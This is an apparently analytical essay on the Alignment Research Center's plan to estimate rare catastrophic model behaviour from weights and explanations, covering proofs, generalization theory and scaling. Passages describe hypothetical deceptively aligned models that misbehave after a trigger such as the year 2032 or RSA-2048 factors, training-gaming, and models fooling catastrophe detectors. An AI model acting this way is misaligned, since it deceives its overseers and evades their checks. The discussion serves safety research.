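The table omits proved bounds because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers them unworkable as a long-term goal for large networks. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the programme's most ambitious goals as finding explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extending this to models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. ARC could reach all these goals without proving anything about a particular model.

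### One in a million, three times

A best estimate can depend heavily on one assumption. In an example from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a program classifies an output as catastrophic only if three one-in-a-million conditions all hold. Assuming the conditions are independent gives an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸. ARC says that estimating the three rates would take roughly 3 million runs, instead of the 10¹⁸ needed to sample the catastrophe directly.

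Three million runs, a separate million for each condition, give only a rough answer. A million runs contain one case of a given condition on average, but 37 per cent of the time they contain none. The chance of seeing all three conditions is therefore only about 25 per cent, and if any is missed, its estimated rate is 0 and so is the product. Measuring each rate to within about 10 per cent takes around 100 cases, or 100 million runs per condition. The total is still about 3 billion times smaller than the number of runs needed to sample the catastrophe directly.

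The reduction in computation comes entirely from treating the conditions as independent. In ARC's example, the developer has learned from the structure of the model, the classifier and the inputs that the conditions are independent, apart from small random variations. But someone who had merely failed to notice a connection between the conditions would also get 10⁻¹⁸ under the presumption of independence.

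### A common trigger

Suppose that on one input in a billion, a trigger nobody has noticed makes all three conditions hold at once. The true probability of a catastrophe is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate.

Each condition's separate rate rises only from 1 to 1.001 inputs in a million. It would take about a trillion runs for this difference to match the usual random variation, a thousand times as many as it takes to see the trigger once. The 3 million runs behind the original estimate have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including the trigger.

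The correlation between any two conditions is only 0.001, which an estimator could easily treat as negligible. Even if it tracks the covariances, it returns about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ when it ignores relationships among all three conditions. That is still more than 300,000 times too low, because the rest of the probability is in the third-order cumulant.

Deceptive alignment could create such a trigger. A model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032 might then meet all three conditions for the same reason. Unless the explanation includes the trigger, the presumption of independence is therefore most dangerous in the case ARC most wants to catch.

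For 10⁻¹⁸ to be roughly right, a complete explanation has to rule out common causes far rarer than the conditions themselves. Any trigger for all three conditions must have a probability well below 10⁻¹⁸. For a trigger of only two, the probability must be well below 10⁻¹², since the third would still have to occur by chance. ARC hopes to find such causes by searching thoroughly for structure. But the estimate is 10⁻¹⁸ both when a thorough search found nothing and when nobody searched.

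The matching sampling principle doesn't rule out this mistake either. For an event this rare, even an estimate of 0 is more accurate than sampling with fewer than about a billion runs, and beyond that sampling would begin to find the trigger anyway. With 3 million runs, an estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ easily satisfies the principle. ARC expects its estimators to do much better than the principle requires on networks with a lot of structure, and any assurance about very rare events depends on that expectation.

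Matolcsi, whose objections ARC recommends to its readers, gives an example in which properties of the input may be correlated for reasons outside the model. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears twice in 10,000 test prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². But people who write unkind prompts may also tend to write untrue ones, and that tendency can be found in the weights only if the model has learned it.

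### What a proof costs

A proof must account for the trigger, because a bound that left it out would be false. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how much computation this certainty takes. They trained 151 copies of their small transformer from different random seeds. Each copy reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest, and on average the copies are right 99.92 per cent of the time.

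Their explanation of the network is simple. The attention mechanism, which determines how much each number contributes to the output, gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so it usually outputs the largest.

Gross and colleagues turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. Each is a program that calculates a provable lower bound on the network's accuracy from its weights. They measure the length of a proof by the number of operations the program needs.

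| Proof strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Check all 16.8 million lists | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simpler lists only | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use approximations of the weights | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder handling of shared quantities | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses a theorem about this type of transformer. If the network is right on certain simpler lists made from the same numbers, each with at most three different values, then it is right on the original list too. This reduces the work by a factor of about 4 million.

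The third strategy groups the cases in those simpler lists and assumes the worst within each group, instead of checking every case. The gap between the last two rows shows how much this can weaken the bound. Suppose one part of the calculation depends on x and y, and another depends on y and z. If we take the worst case of each part separately, we may assume two different values of y at once. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving most of the second part's dependence on y into the first part. The proof is about as long as before, but the bound doubles.

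For safety, we care about the upper bound on how often a network fails. These networks get 0.08 per cent of lists wrong, but the second strategy proves only that they get at most 4.69 per cent wrong, nearly 60 times as many. A bound that loose would be useless for a failure that happens once in a billion runs.

Longer chains of calculation make the problem worse. The attention weights come from multiplying several matrices, each of which is a very simple matrix plus a small error. In practice these errors don't build up, but Gross and colleagues knew of no short explanation for why, so a short proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. When they approximated each matrix separately, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became trivial.

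One proposed solution, which cites ARC's 2022 paper, is to replace worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about the typical case. The presumption of independence treats the leftover errors as unrelated, so they mostly cancel and the estimate is much more accurate. But this assumption gives the wrong answer when a shared trigger pushes the errors in the same direction. A developer who switches from proofs to heuristic estimates to avoid loose bounds therefore loses protection against such a trigger.

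Proofs may still be useful for testing explanations. Among proofs of similar length, Gross and colleagues generally got tighter bounds for networks that fitted their simplified description more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to evaluate explanations from any other method, because an explanation must be both accurate and simple to score well. It lists two follow-up papers, from 2024 and 2025, that use the approach.

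### Explanations that nobody can check

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) estimator may have to use an explanation without verifying it, whereas anyone can check a proof step by step. ARC defends this for the "train and explain" version of its principle, in which an explaining algorithm follows the training. If someone proved that this algorithm's explanations lead to accurate estimates on average over random seeds, a developer could rely on the estimates without checking each explanation, because the guarantee would cover the whole process.

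ARC gives two other reasons. The first is that some true explanations contain nothing to check, such as the report that training kept a network with a lucky average. The second is that checking would take too long. For a network with a billion bits of weights, a budget of a thousand runs would grow to a trillion.

This is a good argument against requiring every explanation to be checkable, but the developer's assurance then depends entirely on the theorem about the explaining algorithm. ARC has no such theorem for a network with trained hidden layers. Without one, a developer would have to judge the algorithm by its record, for example by comparing its estimates with sampled frequencies. This works for common outputs, but trusting its estimates for rare outputs on that basis would mean assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones, which ARC's own rule forbids. The developer also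 couldn't tell from the record whether the algorithm had left out a rare trigger or selected considerations that made a catastrophe look unlikely.

### Estimates smaller than their own error

Matolcsi doubts that anyone can reliably estimate very small probabilities for a complex model. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from the dictionary, replies with at least a hundred words, ending with "I want to kill you". A reply could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he can't see how anybody could add them up. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the probability depends on what it finds there.

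An estimator can have a tiny error and still be too inaccurate to train on. Suppose the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸ and the estimate is typically off by 10⁻¹². A change to the model that halves the risk lowers the true probability by 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, about a two-millionth of the typical error. Unless the error stays almost the same when the model changes, training on the estimate would not reliably favour the safer model.

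One of Christiano's older examples is an even worse case. A model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, and then attempts a coup. The chance that a random guess contains one of the factors is about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so even a correct estimate of the risk would be too small to affect training.

ARC proposes to get around this by choosing a distribution of inputs that nobody can sample from. The developer could ask how the model behaves on inputs that contain the right factors, without knowing what the factors are. Hilton suggests the same for inputs that hash to a long string of zeros. On such inputs the model in Christiano's example would always misbehave, which would give training a strong signal. But the estimator would have to deduce this from the weights without any examples, and Matolcsi knew of no method that could. An ARC researcher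 who replied to him agreed that one of the most serious objections was that small estimates would be lost in the noise.

According to Matolcsi, ARC usually answers that the estimates only have to be as good as the model's own knowledge. After a year at ARC, he still couldn't explain what this meant for cases like the ChatGPT example. The answer makes more sense for a scheming model that has its own expectation of how soon its trigger will appear. But finding out what that expectation is would again require eliciting latent knowledge, and it isn't clear how propagating distributions through the network would help.

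The available experiments don't settle the matter. In Wu and Hilton's tests, the methods that extrapolated from activations did worse than importance sampling, and none of their estimates were derived from the weights.

### Training against the estimate

An estimate could be useful for training even if nobody believed the number, as long as it fell when the risk fell. Matolcsi finds this use more promising than quoting the estimate as a real probability, and thinks experiments with much simpler tools could be worthwhile. Winer makes this use in training central to the plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View*.

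However, training on an estimate can lower the estimate without lowering the risk. In the example with the common trigger, suppose training makes each of the three conditions ten times rarer on ordinary inputs but leaves the trigger unchanged. An estimator that doesn't account for the trigger lowers its estimate from 10⁻¹⁸ to about 10⁻²¹, but the true risk is still about 10⁻⁹.

Average guarantees also give less protection once developers select for low estimates. Suppose the estimate is far too low for one training run in a thousand. A developer who trains one model will probably avoid this error, but if she trains a thousand, she has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one model with it. If she then keeps the model with the lowest estimate, she may well choose one of these. Gradient descent searches through possible models much more thoroughly than this, which is why Winer wants an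 estimator that remains accurate even when training selects for low estimates.

In principle, the explanation could account for the pressure, because ARC wants it to record any fact about training that makes the weights unusual. The "train and explain" principle is that every training algorithm has a suitable explaining algorithm. But if the model trains on the estimates, the training algorithm depends on the explaining algorithm, so changing the explaining algorithm to suit the training also changes the training. As ARC states it, the principle doesn't establish that any such pair works together.

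### What the estimate counts

Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires a definition of catastrophe. In the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) training scheme, a catastrophe detector classifies each output as catastrophic or not. ARC suggests building it from copies of GPT-5 that carefully investigate whether the model is doing anything suspicious. One process searches for a distribution of inputs on which the detector flags outputs as often as possible, while another trains the model to produce fewer flagged outputs. The detector may be too slow to run on every input after deployment, so the developer needs to estimate how often it would flag an output.

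That estimate covers only what the detector recognizes. If the model causes a catastrophe once in 100 million runs in a way that fools the detector, a perfect estimate of the alarm rate could still be 10⁻¹⁸. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could find ways to fool it. False alarms can also make the estimate too high. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless output in a million, the alarm rate can't fall below about one in a million unless the model learns to avoid those outputs. To measure a risk of 10⁻¹⁸, the detector would need a false alarm rate no higher than that, which seems very unlikely for anything built from language models.

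The detector also makes the explanation harder to find. ARC's principle treats the model and the detector as a single network, so the explanation has to cover both. A developer who used copies of GPT-5 to check a small model would need to explain GPT-5 as well.

Real catastrophes might also develop over long interactions. When a member of Hilton's audience raised this, Hilton agreed that the method would have to cover a model's whole course of action, including any Python programs it runs. He admitted that this sounds "scarily ambitious".

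ARC plans to rely on mechanistic anomaly detection when a model can fool its detector. Developers would first make the detector robust enough that the model could fool it only by deliberately working out how. They would then explain why the detector normally finds nothing wrong, and flag any input on which it does so for an unusual reason. Training would penalize the model both when the detector finds a problem and when an input is flagged. Anomaly detection is therefore less optional than Winer's list of ingredients suggests, at least for models smarter than their detectors.

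Winer's list also includes something to align the model to. He wants a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs or the resulting states of the world, even if the function is slow and impractical. He considers this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

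## Can a model be explained without explaining why deep learning generalizes?

An ARC estimator uses a network's weights, an explanation of their structure and a description of the inputs. It does not use a theory of why training tends to produce networks that do well on new data. Nobody has such a theory for large networks, so ARC's programme would have to wait if it needed one.

### The argument for independence

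The argument that ARC can do without a theory of generalization has three premises:

1. Once training ends, the weights define a computation, which gives a particular output for every input.
2. If somebody specifies how the inputs are distributed, the network's average behaviour on them is a mathematical fact about that computation.
3. This fact depends only on the computation and the inputs, so an explanation of it doesn't have to include the reason training arrived at these weights.

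It follows that someone can explain what a network does without explaining why deep learning generalizes.

Suppose a network reads ten bits and should answer 1 when exactly one of the first two bits is 1. It trains on 100 of the 1,024 possible inputs and then answers all 1,024 correctly. Someone who examines the weights might explain the perfect score by finding that one neuron detects when the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, another detects the reverse, and the other eight bits have no effect.

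However, about 10²⁷⁸ functions agree with the 100 training examples, and nearly all do no better than guessing on the other 924 inputs. Why training found this one is a question about generalization. The explanation of the score doesn't depend on the answer, because the same explanation would hold if somebody had set the weights by hand.

The argument doesn't show that anyone can find the explanation. ARC suspects that a model's structure can be hard to find from its final weights alone, so it wants to follow the training ("train and explain"). But this would record what each training step changed, not explain why those changes help on new data.

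### Two chess networks

A game between two chess networks is a good test of the argument because everything about it is formal. The rules determine the legal moves and the result, the weights determine how each network plays, and any random choice of moves has known probabilities. The chance that one network beats the other from a given position is therefore a purely mathematical fact.

ARC used to allow exceptions even here. It imagined that an explanation could treat some logical facts, such as a queen being worth nine pawns, as things the network had learned by observation. The 2026 reply to Matolcsi drops this idea. Christiano almost certainly wrote the reply, since he had just returned to ARC and it contrasts learning about data with "testing computational machinery", a phrase he also uses in *Returning to ARC*.

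He now wants ARC to explain purely computational systems in full, including the value of a queen in chess. The older position worried him because anyone who accepts the queen's value without explanation could also accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation.

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that if a chess network sometimes decides not to play well, an explanation of the network should also lower the estimated chance of winning in those games, because it has to include the mechanisms by which trying to win leads to winning. The estimator would output only the lower number, with no indication that the network had stopped trying. The explanation should also help to find positions that violate an assumption on which the network's play depends.

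None of this requires knowing why training produces strong chess players. But nobody has explained a strong chess network in this way, and Christiano expects the mechanistic part to be just as hard as for a language model. The example shows only that the question makes sense without a theory of generalization, not that ARC can answer it.

### What a theory of generalization would explain

A theory of generalization would let us predict how well a type of network will do on new data, given the training method and the training examples. Classical learning theory approaches this by bounding the gap between a model's error on its training examples and its error on new examples from the same source.

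In the simplest version, a network can compute at most H different functions and trains on n random examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for every one of these functions is at most

√((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A network with a million weights of 16 bits each can have at most 2^(16,000,000) settings, so ln H is at most about 11 million. With 50,000 examples, the formula limits the gap to about 1,050 percentage points, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Bringing the limit down to 10 points would take about 550 million examples.

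The limit is loose because it has to hold for every function the network could compute, including one that memorizes the examples and guesses on everything else. A better theory would have to explain why training usually avoids such functions. It would also need assumptions about the data, since no learning method can generalize on arbitrary data (the "no free lunch" theorem).

### Learning mechanics

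Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is already emerging, and they propose calling it learning mechanics. Like the mechanics of gases, it would mostly describe coarse statistics and average cases, without following every component. They want it to cover the training process, the network's internal representations, the final weights and performance.

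Some evidence comes from simplified networks whose training theorists can solve exactly. A deep linear network has several layers of weights but no activation functions. With suitable data and starting weights, it learns the strongest patterns first, and theorists can calculate when it will learn each one. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simpler functions before more complex ones.

Other evidence comes from the theory of infinitely wide networks. If the weights are scaled one way, they barely move during training, and the network behaves like a linear model whose error on new data theorists can predict accurately. But its internal features never change, so these calculations often overestimate how many examples a real network needs. Under another scaling, the features change, as they do in practice.

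Simon and colleagues also point to simple laws that fit measurements of large networks, to progress in understanding training settings such as the learning rate, and to behaviour that many systems share. For example, image generators with quite different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which suggests that a theory could ignore many of their differences.

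The theory is far from complete. Many researchers believe that training favours simple functions, but they have described this preference precisely only in very specific settings. Simon and colleagues list this preference among ten open problems that they expect learning mechanics to solve within a decade. Another of the ten is to work out which features of natural data a theory needs to include.

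They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the mechanisms inside trained networks, to biology. ARC's aims are different from both:

| | Learning mechanics | Mechanistic interpretability | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it explains | How training shapes networks in general | How parts of a particular network work | Average behaviour of a particular network |
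| Level of detail | Coarse statistics | Features and circuits | All the structure the network has learned |
| Result | Simple equations | Mostly descriptions for people | Input for an estimator |

Simon and colleagues think a theory of training can help interpretability researchers, who often assume, for example, that a network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, or that only a few concepts matter on any given input. The theory could show when these assumptions hold and explain how a network's mechanisms form. Simon and colleagues compare its role to that of evolution in biology.

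Interpretability research has also helped theory. Researchers found that networks trained on modular arithmetic, which works like adding hours on a clock, can solve it using periodic waves. Theorists then tried to explain why training produces this solution. The mechanism was explained before its origin, which is consistent with the independence argument.

Learning mechanics could still help ARC a good deal. ARC's best algorithms rely on the assumption that weights are random, which training makes false. If theorists could describe what trained weights typically look like, ARC might start from that description instead and have less structure left to explain.

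### Facts that are not in the weights

The independence argument assumes that somebody has specified the inputs. That assumption holds for chess but not for a language model, whose inputs come from people, websites and other programs.

Matolcsi gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Barack" with "Obama". We can use the weights to explain how the network produces this continuation, but not why it is usually right, because that depends on who won the US presidential election in 2008 and what people wrote about him. ARC calls such a fact an empirical regularity. An explanation of why the network predicts real text well has to take many such facts as given.

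In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View*, Mike Winer accepts that we have to learn some facts about a model's inputs by observation. For example, we can't learn how often people ask a model for homework help rather than relationship advice by analysing the model. He proposes using samples to learn about the inputs, then deducing how the model behaves on them.

A simple case shows why this can be better than running the model on the samples. Suppose each input is a single number from a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0. The model outputs 1 if the number is above 3, and 0 otherwise. The true average output is 0.00135. If we run the model on 1,000 samples, our estimate has a typical error of 0.00116, almost as large as the true average. If we instead use the samples to estimate the mean and then calculate the average output, the typical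 error is about 0.00014. We would need about 69 times as many samples to get this accuracy by running the model.

The calculation relies on knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve. A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If the inputs followed one with the same mean and variance, the average output would be 0.0072, more than five times the estimate. Using more samples to estimate the mean wouldn't correct this. Winer says the method probably needs at least some prior assumption about the kind of distribution the inputs come from.

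Learning from samples also seems to break ARC's rule against assuming that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. Winer answers that gradient descent has heavily optimized the model to look good to us, and quite possibly to fool us, whereas nobody has optimized nature this way. In his view, ARC can therefore sample nature but not the model. He makes an exception for data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading data on purpose.

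The distinction is reasonable when the inputs are rainfall data or old newspapers. It is less clear when they come from other AI systems, or when the model's own actions affect its later inputs. ARC has done very little concrete work on real data, though Winer thinks this work has recently become a set of bounded technical questions.

### Which facts should an explanation accept?

ARC also needs a rule for choosing which regularities to accept in an explanation. Matolcsi called this his biggest fear about finding explanations. If an explanation may include "Obama follows Barack", it might also include "the model behaves nicely when asked to", which is just as consistent with the tests. But the second could hide deceptive alignment, so accepting it would defeat the purpose of the explanation.

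Matolcsi raised a related worry about models that rely on tools or people. A model that solves problems by running Python code succeeds partly because the interpreter works, and one that searches the web depends on what it finds. ARC's answer at the time was that the explanation only had to contain as much information about these things as the model did. He couldn't reconcile this with ARC's aim of explaining the model's actual success rate, not just the rate the model predicts.

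Hilton first replied that ARC's best case rested on a more limited goal, a formal framework for heuristic arguments that works convincingly on neural networks. Matolcsi asked for an example of such a framework that would have many uses without dealing with empirical regularities. After discussing it with others, Hilton agreed that no realistic alignment application could avoid dealing with these regularities, because any model that poses a realistic alignment problem will have learned from real data. He saw one possible exception, estimating the chance of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, but didn't find it compelling.

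Hilton still thought that empirical regularities were no harder than formal explanations and would be easier to tackle once ARC had explanations to work with. But he had moved towards Matolcsi's view that ARC should work on both in parallel to some extent.

Christiano's 2026 reply proposes that we prefer simple facts. We can compare the two examples by counting the bits needed to state each one. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so naming "Barack" and "Obama" takes about 31 bits, plus a few more for how often one follows the other. "This model always behaves nicely" is a fact about a particular model, so stating it means specifying the model, which for the largest version of GPT-2 takes 24 billion bits (1.5 billion weights at 16 bits each).

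Although the inputs could come from a process that discards every text on which the model would misbehave, Christiano argues that this hypothesis is too complicated for any learning system to adopt. The explanation should instead contain a huge number of simple facts about the world, from which ARC can deduce how well the model performs. If the model has memorized the values of a random function, the explanation has to list them because no simpler description exists. But he expects a model capable of planning or deception to contain algorithms whose behaviour ARC can deduce.

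This comparison works only if the description of the world can't refer to the model. The estimator already has the model's weights, so "this model behaves nicely" would take only a few words to specify. ARC could forbid such references. That would be reasonable for text that people wrote before the model existed, but harder to justify for data that the model helped to produce, because that data depends on the model.

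The preference for simple facts is also an assumption about generalization. Suppose "Obama" follows every "Barack" in the training text. The text fits "Obama always follows Barack" and "Obama follows Barack until the end of 2026" equally well. We prefer the first because it is simpler, and we expect it to hold for text we haven't seen. A learning algorithm also generalizes by selecting among rules that fit its training data equally well.

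Christiano accepts much of this. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, he agrees that ARC's work can fairly be described as a way of understanding and shaping generalization, because ARC has to describe the real world with learned hypotheses. But he wants ARC to assume only that those hypotheses generalize, and to work out the model's own behaviour by deduction.

A developer can test whether a description of the inputs generalizes to held-out data without a theory of why it does. But she would need to know more to be sure that ARC's description includes every fact the model uses. If ARC's measure of simplicity differs from the inductive bias of training, the model might learn a fact that the description leaves out. Christiano expects to avoid this by learning everything about the environment needed to predict the model's loss.

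He thinks ARC could test this approach quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. He also expects that, if the programme fails, it will probably fail in those settings too. This is a sensible reason to work on the computational problem first, but the proposal for real data remains untested.

### When the inputs change

An explanation of a model's mechanism can sometimes show how the model will behave when its inputs change, which held-out data can't. For example, two networks might learn to distinguish red 10-euro notes from blue 20-euro notes, one using the printed number and the other using the colour. If both classify every training photo correctly, no test on similar photos will tell them apart.

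Now suppose that a share q of new photos are black and white. The network that reads the number is still right every time, but the one that looks at colour has to guess on those photos, so its accuracy falls to 1 − q/2, or 85 per cent if q is 30 per cent. Someone who knows the mechanisms can predict both results without seeing any black-and-white photos.

But neither network's weights contain the value of q. Someone has to measure or assume it, and also assume that nothing else relevant has changed. If the central bank issued a new series with different colours, the prediction would be wrong. We can therefore use an explanation to predict the model's behaviour on any inputs we describe, but not to predict which inputs it will receive.

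ARC hopes that this is enough to improve training. Christiano says developers usually train a model to do well on the inputs they have, and adjust the architecture, the order of the examples or other settings in the hope that it will also do well in new situations. ARC wants to include the new situations in the loss, by estimating how the model would behave in them. The ordinary loss is the same for two models that behave differently only outside the training data.

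One way to describe new inputs formally is to train another network to generate them. Matolcsi objected that this only moves the problem, since the generator has to learn from real data and ARC would then have to explain the generator as well. Winer's reason for trusting nature, that nobody optimized it to fool us, also doesn't clearly extend to a generator produced by gradient descent. If the generator had to predict how people and other AI systems will act in unfamiliar conditions, it might need to be about as capable as the model it was helping to check. Its behaviour outside its own training data would then be another generalization problem.

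### The case for learning theory first

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how data shapes a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines generalization. It starts from much the same problem as ARC. Two networks can do equally well in training but compute their answers differently, so tests can't guarantee that a widely used system is safe.

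Most alignment techniques work by changing the training data. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of good behaviour, or reward it for answers that people prefer. This affects the model's internal structure only indirectly, and nobody understands the steps in between. Research has shown that further training can easily undo this safety training, which suggests that safety training makes only shallow changes to the model.

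The data might even specify the right behaviour perfectly and still produce the wrong model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues show how this could happen using singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning developed by Sumio Watanabe. Suppose that two solutions fit the training data. Solution u is simple but slightly wrong, and solution v is complex but right. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is approximately

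(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u))·n + (λ(v) − λ(u))·ln n.

Here ℓ is a solution's average loss on the data and λ measures its complexity. The first term is negative because v has the lower loss, and its magnitude grows in proportion to n. The second term is positive because v is more complex, but it grows only with the logarithm of n. The simple solution can therefore be favoured until there are enough examples.

Suppose, for instance, that v, the right solution, has a loss lower by 0.001 and a complexity higher by 10. With 100,000 examples, the total is −100 + 115 = 15, which favours the wrong solution by about 3 million to one. The right solution becomes favoured only after about 117,000 examples. If the simpler solution is to look aligned without being aligned, it might still be favoured after more than a hundred thousand correct examples.

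There is some evidence that ordinary training behaves similarly. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and others in which small transformers first approached a simpler solution that generalized, then moved to a more complex one that memorized. The experiment supports the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, but not the claim that simple solutions tend to be misaligned.

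Singular learning theory (SLT) may not transfer well to deep learning either. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that most of its results concern Bayesian inference, not gradient descent. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that finite size and high dimensionality limit the theory's practical use for real networks, even as a model of Bayesian learning.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also argue that trial and error won't be enough. Early engineers built steam engines by tinkering, but accidents became more common as they ran the engines at higher pressures and temperatures, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. Advanced AI could similarly create conditions far from anything in its training data. This is a good argument for having some theory, but it doesn't show which theory is needed. An engineer might calculate whether a particular boiler will burst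 without a general theory of how to design engines, and ARC is attempting something closer to that calculation.

The argument for learning theory is strongest for developers who can influence a model only through its data. They have to predict what structure a dataset will produce because they can't inspect the trained model well enough to find out. If ARC succeeded, they could estimate the trained model's behaviour instead of predicting it from the data alone, and could train the model further to improve its estimated behaviour. But if this training failed to make the model safer, they would learn from ARC's explanation only that they had a problem. They would need to understand training to know what to try next.

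### Bets that may fail together

Christiano doubts that understanding generalization will be enough, because he thinks the methods based on it could all fail for the same reason. These methods require developers to find a change to training that improves how the model generalizes without making it much less capable. But no matter what developers change, very capable models might learn training-gaming, his term for doing whatever training is most likely to reinforce.

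Suppose developers have ten methods, each with a 30 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is about 6 in a million. If the methods would all fail together because of training-gaming, the chance is 30 per cent, and adding an eleventh method of the same kind wouldn't help. Christiano argues that ARC's approach would probably still work in that situation, because it would estimate what a model would do outside training and directly penalize bad behaviour there.

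This is a reason to pursue ARC's approach alongside learning theory, not instead of it. Whether training-gaming appears regardless of the data and the training method is a question about generalization. With a theory that answered it, developers would know whether they can rely on adjusting the training to prevent training-gaming. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a possible reason why training could select a misaligned solution, but in their account this depends on the amount of data and the complexity of the alternatives, both of which developers might be able to influence.

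## Does the theory need to explain why scale helps?

Larger networks trained on more data make fewer errors, and the improvement follows a regular curve called a scaling law. Researchers disagree about why. ARC can ignore the disagreement when it analyses an existing model, but not if it wants to predict before training how a model will behave.

### Models that exist and models that don't

To certify a trained model, an estimator works from that model's weights. The function those weights define doesn't depend on whether a network ten times larger would do better. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano accordingly plans to predict how "a given model" will generalize.

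A developer deciding whether to train a larger model has no weights to analyse yet, so she has to rely on scaling laws. For example, if the avoidable part of the loss falls by 10 per cent each time the model doubles in size, it should fall to about 73 per cent of its original value (0.9³) in a model eight times larger. Simon and colleagues class scaling laws with Kepler's and Boyle's laws as simple formulas that fit measurements, and they list predicting scaling laws from theory as an open problem. But even with a perfect forecast of the loss, the developer wouldn't know how the larger model achieves it, because an honest model and one that is honest only until 2032 could have the same loss.

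In principle, a heuristic argument could make the forecast. Training is a computation, so an estimator could treat a training run and a test of the resulting model as one program, and estimate the average result over random seeds. But under the matching sampling principle, the estimator would only have to do as well as sampling given the same computing time, and here each sample is a complete training run. Matching the accuracy of ten samples could take as long as training the model ten times. The estimator would also need an explanation of what training tends to produce, which is the theory of training that ARC hoped to do without.

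ARC's plan to build the explanation during training would help somewhat, because the developer could estimate the risk at intervals and stop training if it rose. She still wouldn't know in advance whether the run was worth starting or what safeguards it would need.

The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* calls for long-term research into scaling laws for safety. It compares them to the gas laws, which engineers used long before the kinetic theory of gases explained them at the level of molecules. With a similar theory of networks, developers might be able to anticipate abilities that appear only in larger models. They would still have to examine a particular large model to find out whether it is safe.

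### The second bet

Scale matters to ARC mainly because larger models may be harder to explain. Christiano bets that explanations exist and that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. He calls the second bet a bold hypothesis about "the scaling laws for finding vs explaining phenomena" and rates its chances at "less than 50-50".

Christiano bases his optimism on the history of mathematics. Mathematicians have found, and reliably explained, thousands of interesting phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviours, and he hopes it could also find their explanations if researchers knew how to set up the search.

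The history is less encouraging about how much work an explanation takes. In 1978 John McKay noticed that 196,884, a coefficient of an important function in number theory, is one more than 196,883, the smallest number of dimensions in which a huge symmetry group called the monster can act in a non-trivial way. Once both numbers were known, spotting the coincidence took a single addition. Explaining it took several mathematicians years, and Richard Borcherds proved the main conjecture only in 1992. A heuristic explanation might have taken less work than a proof, and discovering the monster was itself a lot of work. But the mathematicians had no deadline, whereas ARC's algorithm has to finish at about the same time as training.

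The record also provides little evidence about how the effort needed to explain a phenomenon grows. Until recently, it included only phenomena simple enough for a person to notice. Even if explaining those always took about as much effort as finding them, the same might not be true of behaviours that only gradient descent can find.

One commenter said this sounded like a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that the bet might well fail but isn't really related to P = NP. If P = NP, computers could quickly find any solution that is quick to check. ARC's bet is more modest because it allows the search for an explanation to take about as long as the search that produced the behaviour, however long that was. He also said ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training itself.

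### Why the two searches might cost the same

The older post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a more detailed argument for the bet. If a computer finds a model by trying every possible setting of the weights, the time this takes depends on the length of the weights' description, so an explanation of the same length would take no longer to find. Local search instead makes small random changes to the model and keeps those that help. The argument then requires that whenever a small change improves the model, an equally small change to the explanation accounts for the improvement. The Alignment Research Center thought it very plausible that an argument covering local search would extend to gradient descent, but did not show this.

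The post also gives an example of an explanation longer than the thing it explains. The rules of Conway's Game of Life take perhaps 200 bits to write down, but explaining a regularity in the game might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. Trying every such pattern would mean checking 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as many candidates as trying every 200-bit set of rules.

ARC's solution is to find the pattern by running the Game of Life. Gliders, for instance, cause a noticeable correlation only because they often form by chance, so someone who simulates random cells for as long as the model does will find them. ARC conjectured that the computation needed to find an explanation is limited by the computation needed to find the model and run it.

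This works for gliders because they are common. If a catastrophic pattern appeared once in a trillion runs, finding it this way would take about a trillion runs. ARC set out to avoid this problem with sampling. To find the pattern sooner, the search would need some clue to it in the rules.

### When the model grows a hundredfold

If an explanation is about as large as the network and takes about as long to find as the network takes to train, the developer needs about twice as long as for training alone. Whether the total stays at double for larger models depends on how fast training time and the time to find an explanation each grow with model size.

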